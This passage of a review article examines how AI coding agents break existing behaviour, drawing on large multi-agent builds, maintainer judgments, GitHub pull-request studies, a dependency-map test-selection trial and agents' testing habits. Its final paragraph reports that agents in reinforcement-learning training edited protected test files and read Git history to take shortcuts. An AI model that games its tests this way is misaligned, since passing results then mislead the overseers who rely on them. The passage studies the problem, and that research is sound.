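It is unclear how much the large team helped. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) reports that the developer behind the failed build later used one agent to write a simpler browser in three days. That browser displays basic web pages and has about 20,000 lines of code. The comparison isn't fair, because Cursor's project had a much wider scope and ran largely without human help, but displaying a simple page evidently doesn't require hundreds of agents.

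### A C compiler checked against GCC

A compiler is easier to check than a browser because large test suites and a trusted alternative already exist. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one in two weeks. The agents had no planner. Each claimed a task by adding a small text file with the task's name to the shared code. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, submitted the result and deleted the file.

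At first, each agent could pick a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program, such as the database SQLite. This second check was necessary because an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project.

The division of work failed when the agents reached Linux. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, is one huge program, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini separated the bugs with the help of GCC, an established C compiler:

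1. GCC compiles most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handles the rest.
2. If the resulting kernel works, the fault is not in the files that the new compiler handled.
3. If the kernel fails, GCC recompiles some of those files, and the test runs again with fewer suspects.

If each test halves the number of suspect files, about ten tests are enough to find one faulty file among 1,000. Agents could then work on different bugs in different files. Using GCC as a reference is similar to PatchDiff's comparison with the developers' patch, except that GCC was available while the agents were working.

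Fixing every file separately was not enough, however. Some pairs of files worked when the new compiler handled either one, but not when it handled both:

| File A | File B | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| New compiler | GCC | Works |
| GCC | New compiler | Works |
| New compiler | New compiler | Fails |

Carlini needed another round of tests to find these pairs, because checking one file at a time would never have revealed them. They resemble the patches that pass alone but fail when merged.

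Comparing a program with a trusted one saves people from writing down every expected result, but a kernel that starts successfully may still contain faults in code the test didn't run. The method also requires a trusted program that does the same job and can replace the new one piece by piece. GCC could fill that role here because it and the new compiler can each compile part of the same kernel. A company writing a new product usually has no such program to compare against.

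Near the end of the project, the agents often broke existing features when adding new ones. Carlini responded with continuous integration and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking existing code. He gives no regression rates from before or after the change, and he also writes that fixes and new features frequently broke existing ones when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. It is therefore hard to tell how much the stricter checks helped.

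Breaks could slip through partly because agents didn't always run every test. Left alone, they would spend hours on tests, so Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. The sample differed between agents but stayed the same each time an agent ran it, so the agent could see whether a test that had passed before was now failing. An agent running a 10% sample has a one-in-ten chance of noticing that it has broken a particular test. Sixteen independent samples would together cover about 81% of the tests, but another agent might find the break only after the faulty change was in the shared code.

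The finished compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, but on ordinary PC processors it relies on GCC for one startup step, because the code it generated for that step was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. It still can't compile some other projects. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, reviewed the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation". His review supports the claim that the agents wrote a real compiler, but it doesn't measure how often they broke it along the way.

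### Bun's existing test suite

Sumner's project had a simpler goal, since the Rust version of Bun was supposed to behave exactly like the Zig version. Sumner (2026) explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Zig leaves it to programmers to free memory at the right time, which had caused many crashes and leaks. Bun's tests, which were written in TypeScript and made about a million checks, all ran on either version without changes.

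Before the agents started, Sumner spent three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig into Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory and recorded the answers in a shared table. This gave all the agents the same conventions, which the two agents writing one class in the earlier experiment had lacked. After a trial on three files, the agents began translating all 1,448.

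Within two minutes, the agents were interfering with each other because many of them shared one working folder. One ran a Git command that temporarily removes uncommitted changes, another restored stored changes, and a third discarded all uncommitted work. The disk was too small to give each agent its own folder, so Sumner banned the commands and later divided 64 agents among four folders.

Two other agents reviewed each change. They saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong. One reviewer caught a fault in how Bun closes a connection to another program:

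1. Bun asks an outside library, libuv, to close the connection. libuv does so a moment later and needs the connection's memory until then.
2. The translated code frees that memory immediately, because Rust automatically cleans up data that the current block of code no longer needs.
3. libuv then uses memory that is no longer valid, and Bun frees the same memory a second time.

The code compiled and looked reasonable, but it broke the agreed behaviour between Bun and libuv. Sumner's examples are bugs that reviewers caught. They don't show how many bugs the reviewers missed, so they are consistent with the poor results of model reviewers in BOBA-Bench.

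According to Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, nothing worked when the agents finished translating the code. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours, then spent about two more days getting the tests to run and another two or three making them pass in continuous integration. Like Cursor's team, Sumner let the code stay broken for a while, which avoided stopping all the agents for every small error, but he required all the tests to pass before he merged it.

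Gergely concludes that a rewrite like this needs an extremely robust test suite and an engineer who knows the program very well. The tests could catch a broken old feature only if they covered it.

On 19 July 2026, Willison (2026) confirmed that Anthropic's Claude Code, which runs on millions of devices, already contained the Rust version of Bun, while Bun itself still offered it only as a pre-release. The translation evidently works well enough for Claude Code, but Claude Code probably uses only some of Bun's features, so this is weaker evidence that the rest work.

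## Records from real repositories and judgments by maintainers

Claude Code's use of the Rust version of Bun shows that one very large change by agents worked outside a test suite. To learn what usually happens, researchers have asked maintainers (the developers who decide what enters a project) to judge agents' patches and have tracked tens of thousands of agents' pull requests on GitHub. These records cover ordinary work, but they include a broken feature only if somebody noticed it.

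### Maintainers judge patches that passed

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes how four active maintainers reviewed 296 patches written by agents. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, took the patches from runs of five models on 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

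The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or ask for changes, and gave their main reason. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch, and mixed in 47 of the developers' reference patches. The blinding was imperfect because a maintainer could recognise a change that the project had merged years earlier.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference patches, although their projects had merged all of them. METR therefore reports every result as a share of that human baseline:

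```
maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches
34 / 68  =  50% of the human baseline
```

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the benchmark's tests. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than on the benchmark. The baseline is uncertain because it comes from 47 patches, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%. The 50% in the example could therefore be anywhere from 42% to 62%.

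The maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection: poor code quality, failure to fix the issue, and damage to other code. METR shows the split in a chart without giving percentages. In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the software company Azul reads the chart as showing that damage to other code was rarely the reason. METR describes the newer Claude models' progress mainly as an improvement in code quality.

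However, the study was poorly suited to finding regressions. The maintainers could not run tests, and METR had told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. The category for damage covered only patches that touch unrelated code and break it. The currency change in the shop example edits the right file, so a maintainer who noticed the broken invoices might have put it in a different category. A patch with several faults was counted only under its main fault.

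The gap between passing tests and maintainer approval also varied by repository, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so a strict reviewer could explain much of the difference. The agents had a single attempt, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR therefore does not claim that agents are unable to satisfy maintainers.

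### Why agents' pull requests go unmerged

Most studies of agents' real pull requests use the AIDev dataset, which contains 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, according to *VeeReview* (2026). They come from OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied the 33,596 pull requests from more popular projects, of which 71.5% were merged.

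Each additional automatic check that failed on a pull request's last commit was associated with about 15% lower odds of a merge. The count of failed checks leaves out breaks that the agent repaired before that commit, and it includes failures unrelated to behaviour, such as bad formatting.

The researchers also sampled 600 rejected pull requests to read, but 38 had since disappeared. The percentages below are shares of the remaining 562.

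| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody engaged with it | 228 | 40.6% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25.3% |
| Failed builds, tests or deployment checks | 99 | 17.6% |
| Unwanted, empty or misdirected change | 46 | 8.2% |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 | 6.0% |
| Ignored instructions or licence problems | 13 | 2.3% |

Failed checks account for 99 (30%) of the cases in which somebody engaged. Ehsani and colleagues have no separate category for regressions, so they group together old tests that broke, new tests that failed, and code that doesn't build. One of their examples is a reviewer asking Copilot to fix merge conflicts.

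*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) sorted 306 unmerged bug fixes into 14 reasons for rejection, attributing 21 (6.9%) to failed checks and only one (0.3%) to a breaking change. But Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, read 326 unmerged fixes from the same dataset and found that test failures were one of the two most common reasons. The results probably depend heavily on how researchers choose a single reason for a pull request closed without explanation.

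A low number of failed checks isn't very reassuring, because the checks often don't cover the changed code. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, Moran (2026) found that existing tests run 61.5% of the lines that agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, no existing test ran any changed line. A test that never runs the changed code will generally give the same result before and after the change, so most of the Python pull requests were very unlikely to fail a regression test even if they broke something.

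### Who merges, and what needs fixing afterwards

A merge is also weak evidence that someone else checked the change. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the same account opened and merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) inspected 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found no visible feedback or reviewer edits in 288 of them (79%), though some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

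Comparisons of merge rates partly measure who is allowed to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looked at 1,059 agent and 953 human pull requests meant to make programs faster. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agent pull requests and 53% of the human ones. Human authors also often merged their own work without approval. In the repository of Airbyte, a tool for moving data between systems, a third party approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, and the authors themselves merged 136 of the other 145. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the merge rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans, a difference that could be due to chance.

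Repairs after the merge are better evidence of faults. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched for them in four steps:

1. They looked for later pull requests that developers or agents merged into the same repository within 30 days.
2. They kept those that AIDev labels as fixes.
3. They required the fix to edit at least one file that the first pull request had edited, ignoring files such as changelogs that nearly every change touches.
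4. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the fix repaired the specific change. When a researcher rechecked 60 of the fixes it had confirmed, 54 held up.

Over the same period, 74 of 2,012 merged agent pull requests (3.7%) needed such a fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human ones (2.3%). Within the same repositories, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). This is the best comparison with human work among these records because it accounts for differences between projects and covers what happened after the merge, but it doesn't account for the difficulty of the work.

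Some fixes finish work that the first pull request left incomplete, rather than repair a regression. The third step also excludes the damage that is hardest to see. In the shop example, the agent edits `prices.py`, but a developer who discovers the wrong totals might repair them in `invoice.py`. The study would not count that repair because the two changes share no file.

Removal rates are a cruder measure, but they support the same conclusion. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that developers or agents later removed 7.3% of the functions and classes that agents had added, and 4.1% of those that humans had added. The median time to removal was 3 days for agents' code and 34 days for humans'. Some removals may only be tidying up, so these figures measure how long the code lasted better than whether it broke anything.

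### Breaking changes by agents and humans

Agents do better than people on another measure, how often their edits change an interface. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, wrote a program that compares Python files before and after each commit and looks for 17 kinds of interface change, such as a deleted function or a changed argument. It flagged 805 of 23,333 file edits by agents (3.45%) and 2,733 of 36,991 by humans (7.40%). The rates per pull request were 11.3% for agents and 21.2% for humans.

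However, the human pull requests were much larger, averaging 36 file edits compared with about five for the agents. The human total also seems to come from relatively few pull requests. If the published shares refer to the same pull requests as the file edits, the affected human pull requests averaged about 13 flagged edits each, compared with between one and two for the agents.

The overall comparison hides a difference between kinds of work:

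| Kind of work | File edits flagged, agents | File edits flagged, humans |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fixes | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Speed improvements | 4.12% | 0.90% |
| Reorganising code | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Routine upkeep | 9.35% | 4.95% |

The result for reorganised code is more worrying, because reorganising code isn't supposed to change its behaviour. But the program never runs any code, so it counts risky edits, which may do no harm. A flagged function may have no users, or the same pull request may have updated every caller, and developers sometimes change an interface on purpose. The program could also miss the currency change, because a Python function doesn't have to declare what type of value it returns.

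### Overlapping files and conflicting text

Agents' pull requests can also conflict with newer code or with each other. For *AgenticFlict*, Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) took unmerged agent pull requests from AIDev and used Git to try merging each one into its project. Of the 107,026 they could process, 29,609 (27.7%) had a textual conflict. The rate was about 10% for the smallest changes and nearly 30% for those of around 25 lines.

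The 27.7% conflict rate applies only to unmerged pull requests. Those 29,609 conflicts are about 3% of all the agent pull requests in AIDev, although developers may have resolved others before merging. A pull request can also develop a conflict while it waits, because the project's code keeps changing. Ogenrwot and Businge cite an earlier study in which conflicts explained just over 1% of rejections, so many of these conflicts may be a result of neglect. They give no conflict rate for human pull requests.

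*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* looks at pairs of agent pull requests that were open at the same time, and it separates two things that are easy to confuse:

| Pairs of pull requests | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 577,045 open at the same time | Whether both edit the same file | 42,600 (7.4%) |
| 5,936 that share a source file and both ended up merged | Whether Git reports a textual conflict | 1,252 (21.1%) |

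A shared file is often harmless. In a third of the overlapping pairs, the only shared files were ones such as documentation and configuration. But in the smaller sample of 167 conflicts mentioned earlier, 79 were between pull requests that had edited no files in common.

This happens when the two start from different versions of the program. Suppose agent A starts from Monday's version and edits `prices.py`. On Tuesday, a developer changes `prices.py` too. Agent B starts from Wednesday's version and edits only `invoice.py`, but its copy contains the developer's change. When Git compares both copies with Monday's version, it finds two different edits to `prices.py` and reports a conflict. The researchers were able to reapply both patches to a common starting version for 48 of the 79 pairs, and every one of those conflicts disappeared. Those conflicts arose because one agent's work was out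 of date, not because the other agent had interfered with it.

The researchers did not build the merged programs or run their tests, so it is still unknown how often agents' patches in real projects merge cleanly and then fail. Such failures may be found among the 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles. In 80% of these pairs, the patches shared no file, and some of the agents may have been fixing the same fault in different places, as in the program that applied its discount twice.

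### A company that doubled its pull requests

The strongest evidence against widespread breakage comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized private software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

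| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that the company merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly. If the agents' code had been constantly breaking the product, the company would probably have had to undo many more changes. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository within 7 or 14 days of merging AI-written work. He et al. conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, and the evidence supports that.

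It doesn't show that nothing broke. A revert rate is a share of all pull requests, so it can fall while the number of reverts rises. The company's total output grew 3.1-fold. With invented numbers of reverts:

```
before:   1,000 pull requests,  20 reverts  =  2.0%
after:    3,100 pull requests,  50 reverts  =  1.6%
```

The rate has improved, but the product's users now face two and a half times as many changes bad enough to undo. He et al. found a milder version of this pattern. After adjusting for other changes over time, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold.

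Revert rates also leave out faults that developers fix with a new change, which is usually easier than undoing the old one if later work depends on it. A project like Cursor's browser, where agents kept repairing each other's errors, could have a revert rate near zero while its build was broken. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests as a whole. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and their check on follow-up fixes counted only those by the same author.

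Developers can revert a faulty change only after someone notices the fault and traces it to that change, which may take longer with fewer people reading the code. The company's AI label could also mislead, because developers may have given AI the safer work. Reverts make up a lower share of AI-labelled pull requests, but that figure measures how often those pull requests undid other changes, not how often the company undid AI's work.

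He and colleagues call the company a near-ideal setting for AI tools, with unlimited budgets and many new repositories. They followed developers who used AI, so a person was usually involved. The results may not apply to agents working alone, or to a company with older code. In the company they studied, the productivity gain was small and statistically uncertain in repositories created before 2022.

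### Work that the records miss

All the studies of public repositories depend on recognising which changes agents made. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), for example, relies on traces in pull requests and commits, and it cites an estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 active repositories had such traces in February 2026. If a developer runs an agent privately and removes the traces before submitting a change, the change looks human. Some faults in the human comparison groups may therefore be agents' faults, which would make agents' and humans' changes look more alike than they are.

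Developers also choose what to submit. Someone who runs an agent three times and opens a pull request for the best result leaves no record of the other two runs. Sarkar similarly notes that when agents work side by side, a duplicate that one of them abandons never becomes a pull request. Public records can therefore understate how often agents break things before anyone steps in.

The data is also old for a field that changes this quickly. The agent pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed date from December 2024 to July 2025, and fewer than 2% of them came from Claude Code. In TensorBench and SWE-Chain, newer models broke fewer existing tests than their immediate predecessors, so the rates for current agents may be lower. But developers may also give newer agents larger and riskier tasks.

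Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted follow-up fixes for 30 days after each merge. Half of those fixes came within the first week, which suggests that people find many faults quickly, but the data don't include later fixes, so we can't tell how many there were. A fault that few users would trigger, such as SymPy accepting imaginary coordinates, could go unreported for years.

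## What agents gain from running regression tests before they submit

The follow-up fixes on GitHub came after someone had merged a faulty change. An agent could catch some of those faults earlier by running the project's existing tests before it submits, but it first has to decide which tests to run. The whole suite can take too long, and the tests near the edited file miss callers elsewhere in the codebase, such as `invoice.py` in the shop example.

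The agent also has to interpret the failures. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* that an agent can run all the old tests but doesn't know which should still pass after the change. Some may have failed before the change, which the agent can check by running them on the old code. Others may test behaviour that the request is meant to change, and then the agent has to use its judgment.

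### Choosing tests with a dependency map

One answer to slow test suites is regression test selection, which means running only the tests that a change could affect. This requires a dependency map, a record of which code each test relies on. For the shop, part of the map might look like this:

```
test_invoice_total  ->  invoice_total  ->  find_price
```

If someone changes `find_price`, a program follows the arrows backwards and selects the invoice test, even though it is in a different file.

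A static map comes from reading the code and following its calls and imports, while a dynamic map comes from running the tests and recording what each one uses. Static maps take less work to build, but they can miss a call if the program chooses the function only while it runs. According to Alonso and colleagues, earlier systems tracked dependencies between files, classes or individual functions. If an agent changed `find_price` in `prices.py`, a file-level map would select every test that uses anything in that file, while a function-level map would select only the tests that reach `find_price`.

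Alonso and colleagues built TDAD (Test-Driven Agentic Development) to give coding agents a static map of a Python project. It works as follows:

1. TDAD reads the project's files and lists their functions, classes and tests.
2. It records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which classes extend others.
3. It links tests to code, mainly by file name, so `test_prices.py` goes with `prices.py`. If several files match, it prefers the one in the nearest folder.
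4. When it receives a list of changed files, it looks for tests that the change could affect and gives each one a score.

The score combines a weight for the type of link with a confidence value for how reliable such links are:

```
score = 0.7 * weight + 0.3 * confidence
```

| Link between the test and the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 | High |
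| Depends on the same file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 | Medium |
| Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 | Medium |
| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Low |

A test with several links keeps its highest score, and the list stops at 50 tests by default. The invoice test reaches `find_price` through one other function, so it scores at least 0.66 and has medium priority. The researchers chose the weights by judgment and then let an agent adjust them, so a score of 0.66 does not mean a 66% chance that the test will break.

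The coding agent gets a text file that pairs source files with test files but leaves out the scores. It also gets short instructions to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

### The 100-task trial

Alonso and colleagues tested this with a compressed version of Qwen3-Coder 30B, which they could run on a home computer. The agent attempted the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in three setups. The first gave it no added help. The second gave it instructions to write tests before code, but didn't tell it which existing tests to check. The third added the map to those instructions.

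| | No added help | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks resolved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Patches produced | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Regression tests broken | 562 of 9,245 | 799 of 8,040 | 155 of 8,536 |
| Test-level regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Task-level regression rate | 30.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The test-level rate fell by 70% with the map but rose by more than half with only the test-first instructions. The researchers suggest that the long instructions took up space the small model needed for code, and that the agent attempted bigger changes without knowing what they could break.

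The task-level rate, however, rose slightly, from 30.2% to a reported 33.3% (25 of 74 is actually 33.8%). Alonso and colleagues attribute the rise to the smaller number of patches, since the number that broke something fell from 26 to 25. But any given patch was no less likely to break something when the agent had the map.

They also suggest that the agent with the map produced fewer patches because it held back when it saw a risk. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the agent with test-first instructions and no map produced almost as few.

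The improvement in the test-level rate depends on very few tasks. The paper lists five with severe regressions, and subtracting them from the totals gives the last row of this table:

| Task and its number of regression tests | No added help | Test-first instructions | Instructions and map |
|---|---|---|---|
| astropy-13977 (322) | 322 broken | 4 broken | 12 broken |
| astropy-8872 (80) | 80 broken | 80 broken | No patch |
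| django-13089 (352) | 4 broken | 352 broken | No patch |
| django-11532 (148) | No patch | 148 broken | No patch |
| django-11299 (103) | No patch | 103 broken | No patch |
| All other tasks | 156 of 8,491 (1.8%) | 112 of 7,035 (1.6%) | 143 of 8,214 (1.7%) |

Outside these five tasks, the three setups had nearly the same regression rate. The agent with the map broke 407 fewer tests than the agent without help, and 310 of those came from one Astropy task. Another 84 came from two tasks where it submitted nothing. On the Astropy task, the agent with only the test-first instructions did even better, so the map may not explain the improvement there.

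The five tasks still matter, because preventing a patch from breaking 322 tests is a real benefit. But one or two such cases can't show that the map reliably prevents this kind of breakage, and the researchers did not run significance tests.

In all three setups, every patch that broke a regression test had also failed the targeted tests, so a developer would have had good reason to reject it anyway. The trial therefore can't show whether a map would keep an agent that completes its task from breaking something else.

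A second trial used 25 tasks and a different small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. With TDAD, the agent produced 17 patches instead of 10 and resolved eight tasks instead of six. No patch broke a regression test, with or without TDAD. In a series of tests on ten tasks, shortening TDAD's instructions from 107 lines to 20 raised the share resolved from 12% to 50%. For small models, brief instructions may therefore matter as much as the map.

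### Do agents already run these tests?

A map is most useful to an agent that would otherwise not run the tests. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, studied about 6,000 recorded runs by eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They replayed the agents' commands and ran the hidden tests on the patch as it stood at different points. The table shows how often an agent ran the repository's tests on a changed program and saw them pass at least once:

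| Model and agent program | Runs with a passing test |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent | 90% |
| Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B in mini-SWE-agent | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent | 41% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash in mini-SWE-agent | At most 6% |

Qwen3-Coder 30B, the model from the 100-task trial, issued only 34 recognisable test commands in 230 runs and mostly checked its work with its own scripts. A model like that has a lot to gain from a list of tests to run. Qwen3.6-27B in SWE-agent ran the repository's tests 12 to 16 times per task, so the same list would probably help it less.

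Agents that run tests may still choose the wrong ones. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) examined records of five repair agents on the same benchmark. The agents often failed to reproduce the reported fault and often misidentified the relevant regression tests. Most relied on simple shell scripts and had no tools for analysing the program. These findings support the case for a dependency map, although the agents used models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

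Yang and colleagues also looked at what the agent had tested when it first saw a pass. They classified 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B and checked whether the patch at that moment would have passed the hidden tests:

| What the agent ran | Share of runs | Patch passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests in the repository | 21% | 60% |
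| Only its own script | 5% | 60% |
| Could not be classified | 22% | 70% |

When the agent ran the right test file and saw it pass, 28% of the patches still failed. The agent has the old version of that file, without the targeted tests that the developers added with their fix, so a pass mainly shows that the old behaviour still works. Choosing the right file was associated with a 12-point higher success rate, but some of that difference may come from easier tasks, where it is more obvious what to change and what to test.

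Matching tests by name didn't help much either. The researchers tried a rule that stopped the agent only after it passed tests whose names were related to the edited files. This rule applied less often than stopping after any pass and did not raise the share of tasks resolved.

*How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports a more encouraging figure. When agents kept editing after all their own tests had passed, the patch that first passed them already satisfied the benchmark in 97.3% of cases. But the study included only runs whose final patch was accepted, so it leaves out agents that submitted a faulty patch after seeing their tests pass.

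The benefit of continuing to work after a pass depends on the agent. In SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-27B turned 24 failing patches into passing ones after its first pass and broke three. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they fixed, so stopping at the first pass would have raised its success rate by 1.7 points.

### Tests written from the issue

Existing tests usually can't show whether the requested change works, so many agents write their own test from the issue text. Ahmed and colleagues measured how reliable such tests are. They took patches for 449 SWE-bench Verified tasks from Agentless, a repair system with a fixed sequence of steps, and tests for the same tasks from e-Otter++, a separate test generator. Neither system had access to the hidden tests.

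| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the generated test, failed the hidden tests | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 58 of 176 (33.0%) |
| The same, after revising patches that had failed the generated test | 64 of 251 (25.5%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |
| Passed the developers' targeted tests, broke a regression test | 13 of 223 (5.8%) | 22 of 194 (11.3%) |

The first row does not distinguish bad patches from bad tests. According to *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), the generator produces a test that fails before the developers' fix and passes after it on only 63% of these tasks, so some of the patches passed a test that was barely related to the fault.

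For the second row, the model had up to 15 attempts to revise the patch or the test until they agreed. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22 more patches passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of those 14 was meant to fix a Django page that displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON. The generated test checked only one simple value, which the revised patch converted correctly. For data that JSON can't represent, the patch showed an empty-value placeholder, but the hidden tests required ordinary text. After accounting for patches that were already correct and two that the revision broke, the whole procedure solved five more tasks overall.

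Hiding the generated test and telling the model only whether its patch had passed did not solve the problem. Fewer revised patches passed the generated test, and of the 18 that did, 13 still failed the hidden tests.

The last row is the most relevant to regressions. For that row, the researchers gave the model the developers' own targeted tests, which an agent would not normally have. Between 6% and 11% of the patches that passed these tests still broke existing behaviour, even though Agentless uses the project's existing tests when choosing a patch. For these older models, a complete regression check could have caught roughly that many more faulty patches among those that passed the targeted tests.

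Ceka and colleagues report a similar measure for agent-written tests. In SWE-agent, 17% to 26% of patches passed the agent's own test and then failed the benchmark, compared with 4% to 5% in Agentless. They attribute the difference to Agentless's more structured checks. But these are shares of all patches, so a system whose patches rarely pass their own tests would also get a low figure. As shares of all tasks, the figures in the first row of the table, from the study by Ahmed and colleagues, are 11% and 13%. In BOBA-Bench, an agent's own passing test run was also weak evidence that its work was correct.

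### The limits of regression tests

Regression tests check that a program's old behaviour is preserved, but that behaviour is sometimes faulty. Wu and colleagues describe UnsatGuided, a repair system from before language models that generated extra tests from the faulty program and required repairs to pass them. Regressions became less frequent in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved in only two cases and got worse in two. A test generated from a faulty program can require the wrong result, and an agent that treats every test failure as its own mistake may undo a correct fix.

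Old tests are also weak at checking new code. In the over-editing study, the researchers planted 1,962 small faults in code that agents had written for 271 tasks, then counted how many each set of tests caught:

| Tests | Faults caught |
|---|---|
| Existing tests in the files that agents edited | 45.6% |
| Tests that the agents added | 68.1% |
| The benchmark's own tests | 77.1% |

The first row covers only some of the files, so the rest of the project's suite might have caught more. All the patches had already passed the benchmark, so the agents' tests may also be better here than in unsuccessful runs. Still, an agent that runs only the old tests would probably miss many faults in its new code.

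The same study examined how well tests identify an agent's unnecessary edits. Regression tests alone would be a poor guide, because a test written before a feature existed usually passes without it. The researchers used a method that an agent could apply in practice, undoing the edits one at a time and leaving each one out if the agent's own tests still passed. In a second version, the regression tests had to pass too. The researchers also asked models to review their own patches and drop any edit they couldn't justify.

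| How the edits were checked | Removed pieces that were unneeded | Unneeded pieces found | Patches still accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own tests | 39.6% | 66.5% | 86.6% |
| Agent's own tests and regression tests | 46.3% | 67.3% | 89.1% |
| Model's review of its own patch | 65.7% | 35.5% | 98.2% |

Adding the regression tests kept some patches working, but more than half of the 863 pieces of code removed were still needed. About one patch in nine no longer solved its task. Most of the wrongly removed code implemented behaviour that neither set of tests covered. The models' own reviews did much less damage but left about two-thirds of the unneeded code in place. The reviews covered a larger set of patches, so the comparison is approximate.

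Testing also takes time that an agent could spend on the repair. Wu and colleagues cite a study of earlier repair systems in which larger test suites led to fewer patches that passed the tests without being correct. Sometimes, though, they also led to fewer correct fixes within the time limit. A dependency map could shorten testing by leaving out irrelevant tests, but the trial of TDAD did not measure the time saved.

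## Regression tests and integration checks as a training reward

Test results can also change the model if training uses them as a reward. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, each attempt gets a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Li²SAO* (2026) scores patches much as SWE-bench does. A grading program applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the repository in a new container (a sealed software environment), restores the protected test files and runs the tests. The reward is 1 if every targeted test and every regression test passes, and 0 otherwise.

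Restoring the test files matters because agents sometimes edit them. *LEGO-RL* (2026) found an incidence of 2.4% to 19.4% before its researchers added defences. Agents also took shortcuts by reading the project's Git history (4.6% to 20.5%).

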